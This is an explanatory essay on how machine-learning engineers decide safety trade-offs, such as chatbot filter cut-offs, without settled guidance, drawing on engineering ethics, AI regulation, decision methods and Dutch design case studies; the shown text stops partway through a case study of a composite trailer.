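# How Machine-Learning Engineers Resolve Safety Trade-offs When No Established Guidance Exists

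## What it means to decide about safety without guidance

Machine-learning engineers often have to choose between safety and something else that people want from a system, and no law, standard or company rule settles many of these choices. For example, a filter that screens requests to a chatbot may score each request for how dangerous it looks and block those that score above a cut-off that an engineer has chosen. A stricter cut-off stops more people who want help making a poison, but it also blocks more nurses and crime novelists whose questions sound similar. A looser cut-off does the reverse. Better training can reduce both kinds of mistake, but somebody still has to choose a cut-off for even a very good filter, and no rule specifies what it should be.

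A choice of this kind is a *safety trade-off*, in which lowering one risk of harm means giving up something else of value. That may be speed, money or usefulness, but it may also be protection against a different harm. For example, a safety filter may give similar scores to a question from a parent whose child has just swallowed cleaning fluid and a question from a poisoner. Calling the choice "safety against usefulness" obscures the risk on both sides, because a filter strict enough to block both questions could harm the child, and one loose enough to allow both could help the poisoner.

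*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, describes a case where engineers may be able to build an AI agent that explains its reasoning in a form people can read, but only by making the agent slower. The paper advises teams to measure both the safety gained and the performance lost on realistic tasks. It also advises them to "expand the Pareto frontier", which means finding designs that improve safety or performance without reducing the other. Such designs make the trade-off less severe, but a team that knows exactly how much speed it would lose still has to decide whether readable reasoning is worth the loss.

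*Settled guidance* is a law, standard, company policy or accepted professional practice that determines which option to take in a given kind of case. An engineer who has it may disagree with the answer or apply it badly, but she doesn't have to come up with the answer herself.

### Normal and radical design

The distinction between engineers who have an established pattern to follow and engineers who do not is older than machine learning. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Walter Vincenti called their work normal and radical design. In *normal design*, the engineer knows from the start how the device works and what features it usually has, and can expect that a device built that way will probably do its job. Vincenti's example is the aircraft engine before the jet. Its designer took for granted a gasoline-fuelled, four-stroke piston engine, with the cylinders in a ring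 if it was air-cooled and in rows if it was liquid-cooled. The designer's task was to make the engine lighter, stronger or more economical, which could be very hard. The people who built the first turbojets were doing radical design. They could take almost none of this for granted, had never seen such a device, and had no grounds for presuming that it would work.

In *Deciding on Ethical Issues in Engineering Design*, the Dutch engineering ethics researchers Van Gorp and Van de Poel call a project *radical design* if its designers do not know the product's working principle or usual arrangement, or have deliberately abandoned one of them. An incandescent bulb and a fluorescent tube, for example, both give light but have different working principles. Van Gorp and Van de Poel count the choice of material as part of the arrangement, since a new material often forces engineers to find new ways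 of testing.

The distinction matters for safety because a normal product falls under what Van Gorp calls a *regulative framework*: the laws, technical standards and certifiers' interpretations that govern a class of products. In the European Union, for instance, a directive covers machinery with moving parts. Each member state writes the directive into national law, and the directive refers engineers to technical standards. If engineers follow the standards, the authorities assume that the design complies. The framework gives engineers a measurable definition of "safe" and a minimum that the product has to reach. Van Gorp excludes informal rules and company rules from the framework. Settled guidance is broader, because a clear company policy settles a case for the people who work there even if no parliament or standards body has approved it.

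In radical design, the framework only partly applies. Van Gorp and Van de Poel give the example of a driverless vehicle under Dutch law, which required every vehicle on public roads to have a driver. The rule's purpose, safe traffic, still applies to such a vehicle, but the rule itself makes no sense for a machine designed to operate without a driver. From four case studies of design projects, they conclude that engineers in this position rely on norms that their team sets for itself.

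Much machine-learning work looks like radical design because its builders do not fully understand how their systems work. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a field that advances through large-scale experiments and benchmark scores, while theory lags. Researchers tend to start from something that works and explore from there; they seldom predict a result and then confirm it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contrasts large models with ordinary software. Developers of a web search engine can explain what each component does and trace why a given result came up, whereas developers of a large model fit an enormous number of free variables to data and end up without a complete blueprint of the system's internal logic. Traditional safety rules prescribe a part or a calculation, and machine-learning engineers have few of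 either to which they could apply such rules.

The likeness has limits, though, because most teams that build language models now start from a familiar architecture and training recipe. In that respect their work is normal design, but they lack the piston-engine designer's confidence that a product built the customary way will behave in the customary way. Nguyen lists some dependable regularities, including that more computing power tends to improve performance. But these hold only within closely related settings, and engineers could not use them to predict how a new model will answer a question about poisons. Vincenti warned that the distinction is hard to draw at middle levels of novelty, and a good deal of machine learning probably belongs there.

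The comparison with the turbojet pioneers is weakest for engineers who work on products such as medical devices and cars. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) points out that many safety-critical systems are subject to regulation and to rigorous standards that set out accepted ways of managing risk. Some of these standards apply across industries, such as the IEC 61508 series on the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems. Others cover one domain, such as UL 4600, which requires developers of autonomous products to back every safety claim with evidence and reasoning.

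Existing safety standards fit machine learning poorly. A traditional component has a written specification, whereas a learned component has a set of training examples, which will always be incomplete. Engineers cannot formally verify large neural networks at present, so they must rely on testing. The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards.

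One of their examples poses a similar problem to the chatbot filter. A driver-assistance system may work only on freeways, by day and in good weather, so it needs a detector to recognize when the car has left those conditions. Engineers must set the detector to catch essentially every departure while keeping false alarms at an "acceptable" rate. Even a team that follows the whole prescribed process must still decide what rate is acceptable.

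### Three ways to lack guidance

Nobody has written a rule for the filter, whereas the detector has a rule that does not settle the decision. It helps to distinguish these two situations from each other and from a third, in which two rules conflict.

Safety guidance has gaps even in well-regulated engineering. 4TU.Ethics' *Ethical issues in engineering design*, a summary of Van Gorp's doctoral research, notes that some safety decisions in the normal design projects she studied fell outside the regulative framework. An engineer who faces such a decision has to make a rule, even if she doesn't think of it as one.

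A common complaint in the AI industry is that rules are too general to decide a particular case, so engineers must interpret them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of people who build AI products. It covers their work on *responsible AI*, the industry's name for work on fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. In more than 100 of the studies, researchers reported that the available policies, guidelines and tools were too abstract for real development work. The complaint appears in the early studies, and in those from 2024 and 2025 practitioners still had trouble turning their own companies' policies into daily engineering steps.

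Conflicts between rules are harder to spot from outside. 4TU.Ethics reports that parts of the frameworks Van Gorp studied were inconsistent as well as ambiguous. Lending is a likely example in machine learning. Deng and colleagues note that practitioners in finance face both strict fair-lending requirements and limits on collecting and using demographic data. A team that does not know which group each applicant belongs to will struggle to check whether its model treats the groups differently. More detail in either rule would not help, because the team has to decide which rule takes priority or find a design that satisfies both.

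The difference also affects how well outsiders can check the result. An outsider can compare an interpretation with the text of the rule and object that it stretches the wording. But if a team chose a cut-off without any rule, outsiders have nothing to compare it with unless the team wrote down its reasons.

### Formal guidance in late 2026

Lawmakers have paid attention to the most capable models, but they face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Engineering teams face the same shortage of evidence and also have a release date to meet.

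The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies providing general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. These companies can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a document describing how they manage risk. The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank briefing on the expert report of the same name.

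In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a similar document, which must also cover models they use only internally. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

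Both laws therefore rely on the company's own *frontier safety framework*, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Twelve companies had published one when Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

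That is a demanding standard for a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored whether a commitment appears in writing, which may differ from what the company does. Companies also revise these documents, so the scores apply only to the versions reviewed. For an engineer looking for an answer, the wording of the commitments matters more than the total scores, and it leaves at least three decisions open.

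- Where to set the filter for everyday harms. The frameworks concentrate on a few catastrophic categories, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. A question about medication doses falls outside them.
- How much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds rest on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition behind them.
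- Whether to hold back a model when test results are worrying or unclear. Most of the companies write that they "may consider" significant steps such as a pause in development, and it is often unclear who has the final decision.

The last of these also weakens the Californian fine, because a company that has promised only to consider a pause can hardly breach that promise by deciding against one.

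### What kind of evidence exists

The review by Deng and colleagues is the best available overview of how researchers have tried to find out how engineers make these decisions. It covers peer-reviewed studies published between 2018 and August 2025 that gathered data from industry practitioners. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, and 26 used workshops, with 18 of the workshop papers also using interviews. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and questions them as they go, and two ran controlled experiments.

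So at most five of the 161 papers used either of those methods, and researchers know far more about what engineers say than about what they do. Interviews can show which considerations an engineer recognizes and how she justifies a choice, but they are a poor way to learn whether those considerations produced the choice. People give neater reasons afterwards than they had at the time, and an employee talking about safety has some motive to sound careful. Engineers may never mention choices they didn't notice making, such as leaving a default setting in place.

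Observing people can reveal things they would not report. In a 2020 study that the review covers, Kaur and colleagues observed data scientists who trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model. Few of them would probably have volunteered this in an interview. Experiments can show whether one feature of a case affects the decision, because a researcher can change that feature and keep the rest fixed. The whole collection contains only two such papers, so there is very little evidence for claims about what *causes* engineers to choose one option over another.

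Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies that met its criteria for inclusion. They therefore know the field closely, but they are hardly detached judges of it.

The studies' coverage is a bigger problem for this subject. Most of them concern older predictive systems, such as models that classify or score, and Deng and colleagues doubt whether the findings carry over to generative AI. They say researchers still need to study frontier laboratories, and name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Engineers at these companies face safety trade-offs that nobody has faced before more often than engineers elsewhere.

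## What formal methods tell an engineer to do

Judging whether engineers handle safety trade-offs well requires some account of what that involves. Ethicists, decision theorists and software researchers have offered several, and *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024), from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compares five. It compares them by argument and reports no trial on a real project, so it can show what each approach requires and where it might fail, but not that teams decide better with one than without. Interview studies address whether practitioners reason in any of these ways.

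A team should first check that it faces a trade-off. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) lists ten ways in which values such as accuracy, privacy and fairness affect one another, some of them helpful. For example, training a model to withstand deliberately misleading inputs may make it more accurate if the training set is small, but tends to make it less accurate if the set is large. A choice between two values can also affect a third. Engineers can protect privacy by adding random noise to the data or the model. This usually reduces overall accuracy only slightly, but it can reduce accuracy much more for minorities with few examples in the data, which may make the model less fair.

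### Five approaches

The simplest approach is to pick the value that matters most and always give it priority. A team may pick it because a regulator requires it, users prefer it, or the alternative is expensive to build. This takes little effort, but it leaves no room for compromise, and Sanderson and colleagues associate it with "ethics washing", a show of ethical concern with little work behind it. It also sets no limit on how far to pursue the chosen value, so if safety always has priority, the best chatbot filter is one that blocks every request.

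Sanderson and colleagues also describe an approach, taken from Bruschi and Diomede, in which a team deliberately infringes a value and then limits the damage. The team starts from a particular failure, such as a thief getting into a bank account by impersonating the customer, and estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do. It then looks for values it could infringe to reduce that risk. For example, requiring a face image at login makes impersonation harder but reduces privacy. Finally, the team adds safeguards, such as stronger security for the stored images. This ties the decision to a real system and danger. But the team may overlook a failure or misjudge its likelihood, and the safeguards may not make up for the infringement. The ethical questions also come up only after much of the design is in place.

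Teams can bring up trade-offs earlier, during *requirements engineering*, when they work out what a system has to do. They draw a diagram that links each possible component to the values it helps or harms. In an example from Sanderson and colleagues, a bank can identify customers with either an older statistical model or a deep neural network, using either voice alone or voice and face together. The neural network adds 5 percent to accuracy but is harder to explain. The face images add 10 percent but reduce privacy. The diagram records the options and lets the team compare many designs while they are still easy to change. It gets crowded as options multiply, though, and the bank still has to decide how much privacy to give up for 10 percent more accuracy.

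Ranking options by weighted score does produce a choice. The team lists the characteristics it cares about, scores each option on each one, multiplies the scores by weights that add up to 1, and adds the results. The characteristics can be practical, such as how complex a model is, or philosophical, such as how equally it treats people. Sanderson and colleagues concede that the scores and weights can be subjective, and that a degree of egalitarianism is hard to express as a precise number. A weighted score can also mislead even when every number in it is exact.

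The remaining approach is *principlism*, in which people decide cases by making a few moral principles specific and then balancing them against one another. It demands the most explicit justification of the five approaches, and it is easier to appreciate after seeing what a score leaves out.

### Scoring a filter

In an invented example, a chatbot service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its engineers are choosing between two settings of the same filter, A and B, and B is stricter.

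| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 900 (90%) | 970 (97%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 9,990 (1%) | 39,960 (4%) |
| Score with raw rates, safety weight 0.4 | 0.954 | 0.964 |
| Score with rescaled rates, safety weight 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Setting B stops 70 more harmful requests a day and wrongly refuses 29,970 more harmless ones, or about 428 for each extra harmful request stopped. This is hard to see from the percentages, because the rise in harmless requests refused, from 1 to 4 percent, looks small beside the rise in harmful requests stopped, from 90 to 97 percent.

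To score the settings, let safety be the share of harmful requests the filter stops, and helpfulness the share of harmless requests it lets through. A then has 0.90 for safety and 0.99 for helpfulness, while B has 0.97 and 0.96. If safety has weight *w* and helpfulness has the rest, then

score = *w* × safety + (1 − *w*) × helpfulness.

This comes to 0.99 − 0.09*w* for A and 0.96 + 0.01*w* for B, so B wins whenever *w* is greater than 0.3.

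Analysts often rescale each measure before adding, so that the worse option gets 0 and the better one 1. After rescaling, A has 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, B has the reverse, and B wins only if *w* is greater than 0.5. An engineer who gives safety a weight of 0.4 should therefore choose B if she uses the raw rates and A if she rescales them. Sanderson and colleagues call for normalized scores but leave the choice of scale to the team.

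The two answers differ because a weight's effect depends on the scale of the measure it multiplies. With raw rates, one harmful request changes the safety measure by one part in 1,000, while one harmless request changes helpfulness by one part in 999,000. A safety weight of *w* therefore makes stopping one harmful request worth 999*w*/(1 − *w*) wrongful refusals, or 666 when *w* is 0.4. After rescaling, the same weight makes it worth about 285. Moving from A to B adds 428 wrongful refusals for each additional harmful request stopped, so B scores higher with raw rates and A scores higher after rescaling.

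Rescaling has two further defects. With only two options, B wins only at weights above 0.5, however many harmless requests it refuses. The threshold would be the same if B refused 40 percent of them instead of 4. Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the result. Suppose a third setting, C, stops 99 percent of harmful requests but refuses 15 percent of harmless ones. At a weight of 0.4, the rescaled scores become 0.60 for A, 0.78 for B and 0.40 for C, so adding C moves B ahead of A even though C comes last.

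Giving the raw rates equal weights makes one harmful request count as much as 999 refusals, so equal weights aren't neutral, although they look it. An engineer would do better to drop the weights and write down how many harmless people the service should turn away to stop one more harmful request. Colleagues can argue about that number, but few would know whether a weight of 0.4 is too high.

### Total benefit and the worst-off

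Ethical theories can supply a reason for the exchange rate. A utilitarian chooses whatever produces the greatest total benefit for everyone affected. On that view, B is better if stopping an average harmful request prevents more than 428 times as much harm as an average wrongful refusal causes.

Utilitarianism makes clear what the team has to find out, but it does not supply the two averages. Suppose that one harmful request in 10,000 would lead to a death if the chatbot answered it. Setting B stops 70 more harmful requests a day, so it would prevent about 2.6 deaths a year. But it would also refuse about 10.9 million more harmless requests a year, some of them from people in the position of the parent whose child has swallowed cleaning fluid. If one in 4.3 million of those refusals led to a death, setting B would cause about as many deaths as it prevented. Nobody can estimate such small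 probabilities well, so two careful utilitarians could easily choose different settings.

A different rule, *maximin*, which Sanderson and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Rawls, requires choosing the option that does most for whoever ends up worst off. A person who dies of poison is far worse off than a novelist whose question goes unanswered, so maximin seems to favour B, however many novelists there are. By the same reasoning, the team should choose an even stricter setting if that would protect one more victim.

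The parent's question weakens this argument. A child who dies because the filter refused to answer is as badly off as the poisoner's victim, so maximin cannot rank the settings if both deaths are possible under each. Somebody has to decide who the worst-off are before the rule can help. The team could define them as the people who had least to begin with, rather than those who end up worst. That may favour A, because someone who cannot afford a doctor loses more from a refusal than someone who can phone one.

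Philosophers have run into the same problem in health policy. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Theory and Bioethics*, Norman Daniels used Rawls's theory of justice as the basis for his work on access to health care. He later accepted that philosophical theory is too coarse for actual policy and needs fair political deliberation to complete it. The entry adds that even people who share a theory often disagree about what it implies.

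### Six conditions for overriding a principle

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed principlism partly to avoid choosing an ethical theory. Beauchamp was a utilitarian who judged rules by their results, and Childress was a Christian who put duties first. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), they agreed on four principles: respect people's control over their own lives, promote their welfare, avoid harming them, and give each person what they are due. Each principle is binding unless a stronger consideration overrides it, and none permanently outranks the others.

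Users of the method first make a principle specific enough to apply to a case. Justice, for instance, may yield a rule against basing access to a service on ethnicity. If the specific principles still conflict, users balance them. Neither step is a calculation. Beauchamp has written that principles support particular rules and judgements, but that people can't simply deduce those rules and judgements from the principles.

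Balancing could easily become an excuse for doing whatever one likes, so Beauchamp and Childress set six conditions for overriding a principle. Sanderson and colleagues apply them to AI. Put in plain terms, they are:

1. The reasons for the favoured principle are better than the reasons for the one that gives way.
2. Overriding the principle has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
3. No morally better option exists.
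4. The departure from the principle goes no further than the purpose requires.
5. The people making the decision limit the damage it does.
6. They treat everyone it affects impartially.

An engineer who wants to move the filter from A to B would give up some of the good the service does to prevent harm. To show that her reasons are better, she needs some version of the exchange rate, which principlism doesn't provide. She can take it from a utilitarian estimate, from concern for the worst-off, or from *proportionality*, the idea that a measure should suit the problem and intrude as little as possible on other values.

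The remaining conditions cover points missing from the score. Blocking a request may achieve little if the person can get the same answer from a search engine in a minute. B is too strict if a setting between A and B would catch nearly all the dangerous requests. The engineer can limit the damage by having the filter tell people why it refused them and give a poison centre's number whenever it refuses a request that mentions swallowing something. To check impartiality, she needs to know who receives the extra 29,970 refusals, since they may fall mostly on nurses or on people writing in a second language.

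The demand to look for a better option changes the problem more than the other conditions do. A and B differ only on a middle band of 30,040 requests a day, which B blocks and A allows. The engineers could block everything A blocks and send the middle band to a slower, more careful check. If this check stopped 90 percent of the harmful requests in the band and wrongly refused 10 percent of the harmless ones (these figures are also invented), the service would stop a total of 963 harmful requests a day and refuse 12,987 harmless ones. Compared with A, it would refuse about 48 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stopped, instead of the 428 under B.

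The trade-off remains because B still stops 7 more harmful requests than the two-stage filter, and the filter's second check costs money and makes about 3 percent of users wait. But anyone who prefers B must now justify 26,973 more refusals to stop those 7 requests, or about 3,850 for each. A weighted score or a utilitarian calculation would not have revealed this, because both compare only the options people give them.

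Critics reply that the six conditions still leave too much to intuition. Sanderson and colleagues observe that one group of developers may justify its choices by total benefit and another by maximin, and both can claim to have met the conditions. Beauchamp and Childress have answered a similar complaint by doubting that any fixed ranking of their principles would last. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the bioethicist John McMillan makes the more practical objection that newcomers tend to assign every issue to one of the four principles and then let autonomy override the rest. An AI team that let safety override its other principles in the same way would be back to picking a dominant value.

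### Judgement without a deciding rule

If no formula determines how much of one goal to trade for another, the engineer has to use judgement. Philosophers have several accounts of how to judge well without a decisive rule, and three of these accounts suit engineering decisions.

*Casuistry* is the practice of deciding a new case by comparing it with settled ones. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), arguing that moral understanding rests mainly on recognizing clear examples of right and wrong, such as plain cases of cruelty or truth-telling. Toulmin's confidence in the method came partly from working for a US national commission on protecting people in medical research. He recalled in *Equity and Principles* that the commissioners disagreed widely about moral theory but came close to agreement in almost every case, even on detailed recommendations.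 This is one participant's recollection, and the strong pressure to produce a report may have encouraged agreement. Still, it suggests that people may agree that a filter should let a model answer a question even if they disagree about why.

To set the filter by casuistry, a team would collect real requests and start with the extremes, such as a request for a nerve gas recipe and a question about safe paracetamol doses. It would then move to the cases in between, checking whether details such as the mention of a child or a question about which poisons leave no trace change the verdict. The team would base the cut-off on many such verdicts instead of a single weight.

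However, the verdicts depend on the starting cases, which is one of five common objections to casuistry that the article *Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken* lists. A librarian hands over a toxicology textbook without asking why, while a pharmacist who hears a strange request asks questions. A chatbot resembles both, and a team that starts from the librarian will set a looser filter. The article defends casuistry against all five, but notes that the defence depends partly on which version of casuistry one holds.

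Versions of casuistry differ partly in whether principles guide the comparison between cases. In moderate casuistry, principles help people pick out which similarities matter. In radical casuistry, they only summarize earlier verdicts, so it's hard to see how a team would choose between following the librarian and following the pharmacist. Moderate casuistry is therefore more useful to engineers, but it still needs a stock of settled cases, and there are few of these in radical design, where the usual ways of working no longer apply.

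*Reflective equilibrium* gives cases and principles equal standing. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed that people compare their judgements about cases with general principles and adjust either until the two agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Beauchamp and Childress now use a form of it, so principlism is closer to casuistry than it first appears.

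Suppose a team has the principle that the filter must refuse any question whose answer would help a poisoner. The team is also certain that the filter should let the chatbot answer a parent whose child has swallowed cleaning fluid. These conflict, so one has to change. The team might allow an exception for emergencies, then realize that a poisoner could pretend to be a parent. It might next decide that the chatbot should always give first aid and the number of a poison centre, but never say which doses kill. This policy, which again was not among the original options, lets the chatbot answer the parent and still respects the reason behind the original principle.

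Rawls admitted a judgement to the process only if the person making it was reasonably well informed, in a fit state to think, and had nothing to gain or lose from the answer. An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch date fails the last condition, which is one reason to include people from outside the team. Rawls also preferred a *wide* equilibrium, reached by considering rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant facts, to a narrow one, which only makes existing opinions consistent. For the filter, such facts would include how easily poisoners can find information elsewhere.

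Like casuistry, the method can lead careful people to different conclusions. Rawls accepted that even one person might reach more than one equilibrium. The encyclopedia also cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in which the order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' verdicts, and neither reflection nor expertise prevented this. Engineers should expect the same effect. "Seven points safer" and "428 refusals for each extra stop" describe the same change to the filter, but a team may judge it differently depending on which description they read.

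Some critics go further and call the method empty, since its defenders can absorb any objection as one more consideration to weigh. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, largely accepts this but points out that the method does forbid declaring one class of judgements correct in advance or shutting another class out. For a company, this means that both "safety first" and "the customer decides" must stay open to revision. The method has no rule for when to stop. In its full form, a person would have to consider every plausible principle and argument, which Rawls doubted anyone could do, and a team with a release date will have to stop well short of that.

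*Practical wisdom* is Aristotle's term for the trained ability to judge what a particular situation calls for. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observed that young people can become good at geometry but do not seem to become practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particulars, which people learn from experience. Some modern philosophers add that morality is *uncodifiable*, meaning that no set of rules could fully capture what a wise person knows. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024) examines what follows for principlism. If morality is uncodifiable, making principles more specific will help, but they will never capture everything a wise person knows.

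An experienced engineer might see at once that a request the filter scores as dangerous comes from a frightened parent. But she cannot review a million requests a day herself, so she has to build her judgment into a rule, and some of it will be lost. Her judgment is also hard for anyone else to check, because a careless team can claim just as easily that an experienced person judged a decision to be right.

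### Whether a method from medicine suits AI

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) challenges the borrowing of principles from medicine by drawing many contrasts between medicine and AI. One is that doctors often see the effects of a decision quickly, while people who design and train an AI system may never learn what happened to those it affected. People learn from experience only if they find out how their decisions turned out. At least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, by a count he takes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, but he warns that their apparent agreement conceals deep disputes about what words such as "fairness" mean.

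In his view, principles work in medicine partly because doctors share a broad aim, the health of the patient, and have a legal duty to act in the patient's interests. An AI developer has no equivalent of a patient, and a private company's main legal duty is to its shareholders. Doctors also have a long professional history, including scandals that led to specific rules. After the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study and other research, the United States passed the National Research Act in 1974, and the Belmont Report followed in 1978.

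Medicine has also developed ways of turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and detailed codes. Mittelstadt notes that when doctors decide about a patient, they rely on institutional policies and precedents from similar cases, and rarely appeal to high-level principles. If so, an AI company that adopts a list of principles has copied the part of medical ethics that doctors use least. Accountability also differs, since a negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, while a software engineer expelled from a professional society can usually keep working.

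The six conditions show why outside review matters. A committee, a medical board or a court may examine a hospital's claim to have good reasons for overriding a principle, but often only colleagues will examine an AI team's similar claim about a filter.

Some of this has dated since 2019, because the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now place duties on the largest developers, though neither law requires an engineer to hold a licence. Ethicists are no more confident in principles than they were. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) reports that many who work on AI now consider high-level principles insufficient at best. It also criticizes treating AI as new moral ground that needs its own principles. That criticism applies to the filter, because pharmacists and poison centres had norms for answering dangerous questions long before chatbots existed. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026)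 reports that software practitioners generally know the principles, but that it's still unclear which takes precedence when two conflict.

Defenders of principlism can accept most of this and still find principles useful. Sanderson and colleagues argue that principles give developers a shared vocabulary and a starting point for discussion, and can change what a profession values. Mittelstadt's own account of medical history gives this last claim some support. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, stressed the doctor's paternalistic duty to do good and prevent harm, and respect for patients' own choices gained weight only later. It is hard to say how much principles contributed to this change, since laws and public outrage also encouraged it.

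Principlism also requires people to justify their decisions, which is probably its most practical benefit for an engineer without guidance. Sanderson and colleagues recommend that teams look for conflicts early, decide how to rank or weigh the values, and record their reasons. They suggest using the six conditions as headings for the record. For example, a team might write that it chose B because it thinks an average harmful request does more than 428 times the harm of a refusal, and that it rejected a second check as too slow. A reviewer could then dispute the estimate or measure how long the check takes.

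Such a record helps only if someone reads it and can act on it. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organization enforced it and made it part of its culture. The six conditions will probably also help only teams that want to justify their choices, since other teams can fill in the headings afterwards.

Mittelstadt's remedies include licensing developers of high-risk systems, starting with uses such as police facial recognition. He also wants researchers to study the decisions behind commercial AI products, so that local practice can supply precedents for the whole profession. These precedents would be the settled cases that casuistry relies on. But when he wrote, most of those decisions were made inside companies that outsiders could not examine.

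## What case studies of other engineers found

Outsiders seldom see how AI companies make safety decisions, but researchers have closely studied how other engineers make them. Van Gorp and Van de Poel compare four Dutch design projects that Van Gorp studied for her doctorate by observing the teams, reading their documents and interviewing the engineers. Two of the projects had an established design pattern to follow ("normal design") and two did not ("radical design").

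### What the rules left open

One of the normal projects was the design of pipes and pressure vessels for chemical plants. The engineers had to decide on safety valves, material properties and the distance between vessels. A European directive covers such equipment, and a certification organization called a notified body checks new designs against it in each country. Many of the standards prescribe particular hardware and calculations. The engineers believed that a plant designed to these standards would be safe.

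The engineers still had to choose among several sets of standards. The directive also required a risk analysis, but neither it nor the European standards defined which accidents and loads to analyse. This is a serious gap, because a vessel can pass every strength calculation and still burst in an accident that nobody thought to include. The engineers usually took their scenarios from company standards. If there were none, they discussed the scenarios with the customer or asked the notified body for advice. A customer who is paying for the plant may prefer mild scenarios, so the notified body is probably the better adviser.

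The other normal project was an arched bridge over a canal in Amsterdam. The Dutch building decree and the standards it refers to specified in detail how to calculate the bridge's strength, but no rule covered misuse. The arches were shallow enough for people to climb onto and walk along, and the engineers had to decide for themselves whether to do anything about it.

The bridge team also ignored some rules that did exist. Dutch law regulates working conditions on building sites, and a designer's choices affect the dangers builders face. The designers made the legally required list of construction risks, but they did not know exactly what the more substantial rules required and thought complying with them was the contractor's job. An engineer can therefore act without guidance even where it exists, because she thinks it is meant for someone else.

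### A family car under 400 kilograms

The DutchEVO was a radical project at Delft University of Technology to design a sustainable family city car that weighed less than 400 kg empty. European family cars then weighed about 1,200 kg, and even the two-seat Smart weighed 720 kg. The team chose a standard engine, but the floor structure, side panels and doors were very different from those of ordinary cars.

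Low weight makes a car more dangerous for the people inside it. If a 400 kg car and a 1,200 kg car, each travelling at 50 km/h, collide head-on and lock together, the wreck moves at 25 km/h in the heavier car's direction. The heavier car's velocity changes by 25 km/h and the lighter car's by 75 km/h, so the people in the lighter car undergo three times the change in the same short time. A 400 kg car also can't fit all the usual safety systems within its weight budget.

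The accepted measure of crash safety was a set of tests by EuroNCAP, a cooperative of European consumer and government organizations. The team could not make the car this light and still aim for very good results. It rejected the tests after analysing them and concluding that they lead to heavy cars that make people feel safe, and that a car that does well in them may still protect people badly in other crashes, such as those into trees or lampposts.

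The team rejected tests that its own product would do badly on, which invites suspicion, but its criticism of them may still be right. That criticism shows only that a good result doesn't guarantee that a car is safe. The team needed a separate reason to think that a car with a poor result would be safe enough.

The team made its own norms as it designed the car. Two of these were to choose the lightest option and to make the driver feel a little vulnerable, which the team believed would lead to safer driving. The second norm came from members noticing that they took more risks in modern cars than in cars like the Citroën 2CV, a small and very basic French car. Most members were students with little design experience, but an experienced car designer led the project and two other experienced designers worked on it.

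The idea behind the second norm is plausible, since cyclists and pedestrians benefit if drivers slow down when they feel exposed. But passengers are as exposed as the driver and cannot control the speed, and a careful driver can still collide with a careless one in a heavier car. The team's evidence was a few people's impressions of their own driving. One of Beauchamp and Childress's conditions for overriding a principle is a realistic chance of achieving the purpose. To meet it, the team would have needed something like a trial comparing how people drive in cars that feel more and less safe.

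The norm about weight had a different weakness. It depended on the team's decision to define sustainability mainly as low energy use, when they could also have defended another definition, such as being easy to recycle. The team also wanted the car to be "emotionally sustainable", meaning owners would grow fond of it and keep it longer, so they wanted it to be fun to drive. But people who enjoy driving may take the car on trips they would otherwise have walked or cycled, which uses more energy however light the car is. Each definition settled some trade-offs in advance, and the definitions could conflict.

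### A trailer that would not break

The fourth project was a preliminary design for a light composite trailer to carry sand, with a new loading and unloading system. The rules for ordinary trailers cover axle loads, height, springs and turning circles. They also require guards that keep cyclists and pedestrians from going under the wheels. The engineers used only the weight and height limits and decided not to study the rest because they did not think it was relevant to their task.

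The engineers had good reason to distrust some of the existing rules, which assumed that a trailer was made of metal. Many calculations in those rules use "the stress in the material", which is a meaningful quantity in an ordinary metal. A composite combines materials that carry different stresses, so there is no single value to put into the formula, and every rule that depends on that value is useless.

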